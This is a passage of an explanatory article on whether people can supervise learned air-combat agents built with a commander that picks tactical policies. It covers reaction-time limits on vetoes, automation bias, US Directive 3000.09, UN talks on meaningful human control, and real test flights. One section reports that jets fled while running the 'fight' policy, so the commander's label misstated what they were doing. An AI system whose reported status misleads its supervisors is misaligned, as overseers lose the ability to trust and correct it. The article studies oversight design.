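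The approver also can't rank the policies individually. Pope and colleagues found that performance depended on the starting position and the opponent. The aggressive shooter did better from head-on attacking starts, and the policy that sought a protected position did better from neutral ones. Whether a policy is good enough depends on when the commander will use it, so the approver has to judge the whole set together.

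Before a mission, a supervisor can add masks, although forbidding "attack" does not by itself stop an aircraft from firing. Setting a goal is harder because neither Swiss commander has an input for one. The designers fixed the goal through the reward, so a supervisor could not change it to put bringing every aircraft home first. Designers could make the penalty for losing an aircraft one of the commander's inputs and train it with many values, so a supervisor could choose one before each mission. This would change which actions the commander tends to choose but would not rule any out.

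The public code for the two-dimensional system already has settings of this general kind. According to *Heterogeneous Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering*, a researcher can set how often the opponents fight, from never to always, or run the fights without a commander. Both settings apply to a whole evaluation, so someone supervising a fight can't use them to step in.

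### Choosing tactics in place of the commander

A person could take over the commander's job if each option lasted longer. PHANG-MAN's low-level policies suit this because each can keep fighting on its own until the next order.

It is hard to estimate how much performance a commander would lose by choosing less often. Pope and colleagues used one interval for their selector, and the October paper reports results for only one limit on option length. The nearest evidence comes from aircraft that never switch policies. PHANG-MAN clearly beat both of its shooter policies flying alone, so switching helped considerably, but those results don't show how much of the advantage would remain with a choice every five seconds. Researchers could find out by training commanders that choose every 1, 2, 5 and 10 seconds and comparing their win rates. They would need to train a new commander for each interval,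 because one that learned to correct itself after 0.15 seconds would be at a disadvantage if it had to wait ten. They could then let people choose at the slower intervals and compare them with the software.

The events that make the May system's commander choose early could also alert a person. But Selmonaj and colleagues recognise a good firing position only once an opponent is less than 5 kilometres away and within 15° of a jet's nose, and an alert at that point would often come too late. Two of the more agile aircraft meeting head-on at full speed take about 3.2 seconds to close from 5 kilometres to their cannon range of 2 kilometres. The other type has a cannon range of 4.5 kilometres, so one flying at a more agile opponent gets within range in about 0.65 seconds. An interface for people would need to warn them at a much greater distance.

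### Watching with a veto

People need roughly a quarter of a second to react to a simple signal they are expecting. In that time, PHANG-MAN performs about twelve actions and the October simulation runs 25 steps. Since a single step of cannon fire usually destroys a target, a supervisor who waits to see the first shot will usually be too late.

A veto over weapons therefore has to keep the trigger locked until a person unlocks it. The person could unlock it for, say, 30 seconds or within a certain area, and it would lock again outside those limits. They would decide before the critical moment, when they have time to think, but they would be approving shots in situations they haven't yet seen. A shorter unlocked period leaves less time for the situation to change unexpectedly, but requires the person to decide more often.

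For flight safety, an ordinary veto is more realistic, provided that something capable takes over when the supervisor uses it. A supervisor on the ground who cancels an option during a steep dive has seconds at most to understand the dive and recover, so an automatic backup manoeuvre would be better than having the supervisor fly the aircraft.

Groups of aircraft are harder to watch. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Marvin Schaepper, an expert drone pilot who raced against learned agents, said that densely packed groups increased the mental workload and made overtaking difficult to plan and carry out. This is one competitor's experience, and a supervisor would not have to fly at the same time. But a supervisor may have to follow every aircraft in the group, while a racer can concentrate on the ones in the way.

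### The case for supervising tactics

Given these limits, the best argument for a commander architecture is that it lets people make decisions at a level they already understand. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), which summarises a doctoral thesis, reports that simulated agents trained with a team reward developed cooperative tactics that fighter pilots recognised from their own training. If learned behaviour resembles familiar tactics, a pilot can judge whether it suits the situation without following every control movement. One person could then direct several jets and consider facts that the networks have no inputs for, such as a ceasefire that has just begun.

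However, recognising a tactic afterwards is easier than predicting what an aircraft will do next, and the pilots recognised tactics in simulated fights. The argument also depends on the label being right. Jets fled under the May system's fight policy, so the commander's output would have misled anyone who relied on it.

Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated aid, suggests that people would miss such cases. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students performed a simulated flight task, some of them with an aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event that the instruments showed to both groups, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. Students with the aid also followed its wrong advice when other instruments contradicted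 it.

Human review may not prevent a fatal error when a system mislabels a target. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado over the border between Iraq and Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and its operators had about a minute to decide, far longer than a dogfight allows. Other failures also contributed to the deaths, including problems with the Tornado's identification signal.

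Automation bias varies between people. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of a human or an AI adviser. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, while those with the least experience tended to distrust it. Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy. Training and accountability should therefore help a supervisor of air-combat agents, although they don't give the supervisor more time.

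These experiments tested advice and alerts, whereas a label such as "attack" beside a jet describes what the software is already doing. The effect could be weaker for these labels, or it could be stronger, because a supervisor who sees an expected label has no obvious reason to check it. A safer display would show the label and add a warning whenever the jet's movement doesn't fit it, so the supervisor could use the label without having to trust it.

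### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to allow human commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, so a person need not approve every shot. Approving the learned policies and setting limits for a mission can both count towards this involvement.

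A software commander can't take over any of the legal duties of the people involved. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that anyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon with autonomous functions must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

Under the directive, the classification of an armed version of the Swiss systems would depend on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. If a person replaced the commander in the May system and chose each opponent, the weapon might count as semi-autonomous, provided the cannon could be kept from firing at anyone else. In the October system, a person in the commander's place who ordered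 "attack" would still leave the choice of target to the software, so the weapon would probably remain autonomous. If that person could also stop an engagement before it did unacceptable damage, the weapon would be operator-supervised, which is a type of autonomous weapon under the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse these categories and that this can lead to dangerous oversights.

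The directive also calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, that show the system's status and that have clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The commander architecture helps with this because the current option summarizes the system's status and a mask is a simple way to turn a function off. But according to the Federation of American Scientists, the 2012 version of the directive listed failures of human-machine interaction among the causes of unintended engagements, and a misleading option label would be such a failure.

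These rules were under revision in 2026. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. A summary in Small Wars Journal (2026) says the memorandum calls for military AI to be "steerable, and controllable" and makes commanders at every level personally accountable, though the summary ties this accountability to rules on censorship, bias and surveillance, not to the use of force.

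In Congress, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, as described in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). A Senate panel then approved the rules, according to the title of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but this did not make them law.

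### The UN talks and meaningful human control

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of experts had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement by consensus and report to the treaty's review conference in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have not agreed on a definition of these weapons, while some governments and campaigners want regulation or a ban. In drafts, the group's chair called for human judgement and control suited to the context, including limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an operation. A runtime monitor can enforce the limits on time and area without a commander policy, and a commander policy helps with the limits on targets only if it chooses the targets.

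The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in its design or use understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects. On this view, operating the controls is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control.

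The commander architecture does little for tracking by itself. If an opponent stops fighting and flies straight and level to surrender, the October commander's inputs for position, speed and angles would describe an easy target. A single policy with the same inputs would have the same fault. A supervisor could lock the trigger, but tracking would then depend on that person noticing the surrender in time.

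The architecture is more useful for tracing responsibility. If an aircraft shoots when it shouldn't, the selection record shows which option was running, and engineers can look up who trained and approved that network. This works less well when sound policies combine badly. The person who approved the attack policy, the one who approved the defend policy and the one who trained the commander might each reasonably say that their own part worked as tested. To meet the tracing condition, someone who understands the combination well enough would have to take responsibility for it, and the record can't ensure that anyone does.

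### What happened in real aircraft

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials to prepare for a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which tested learned agents in a full-size aircraft, the X-62A VISTA. This modified F-16 later flew the Guardrails tests. Agents first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 it flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA announced in 2024 that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, but did not need to during the dogfights.

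The safety pilots could veto the learned policy's actions, and they worked in favourable conditions. They sat in the aircraft, could feel what it was doing and were qualified to fly it. Their task was to keep a test flight safe, and nobody fired a real weapon. The flights show that a person can supervise a learned policy under these conditions, but not whether a person on the ground could supervise several armed jets.

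In flight tests with the University of Iowa, announced in November 2024, Lockheed Martin tried something closer to letting a human choose tactics. A person in one jet used a touchscreen to give orders to two AI-controlled jets, which worked together against two mock enemies. The weapons were simulated, and the AI-controlled jets carried crews. This is the nearest real-world example of a human in the commander's place, but the announcement lacked the details needed to compare it with PHANG-MAN.

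According to Pierron and Lahire, the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme aims to deploy over a thousand autonomous drones alongside crewed fighters. These drones have no cockpit, so a safety pilot can't take over from inside. The first two designs, from General Atomics and Anduril, flew in August and October 2025. Anduril said that nobody steered its aircraft with a stick and throttle, even on the first flight. The aircraft followed its plan and controlled its own flight. An operator watched and could order it to return and land, but could not take over the flying as an X-62A pilot could.

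In February 2026, the Air Force announced that it was fitting mission software from two other companies, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, to these aircraft through a government-owned architecture. The architecture defines how the software connects to the aircraft, so the Air Force can change one without rebuilding the other. This architecture is modular in a different sense from PHANG-MAN, because a module could contain a commander with frozen policies, a single policy or no learned policy. The announcements about these flights and the ACE flights do not say which of these the software used. Outsiders may not learn much from the official reviews either. When DefenseScoop asked about them for *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon.
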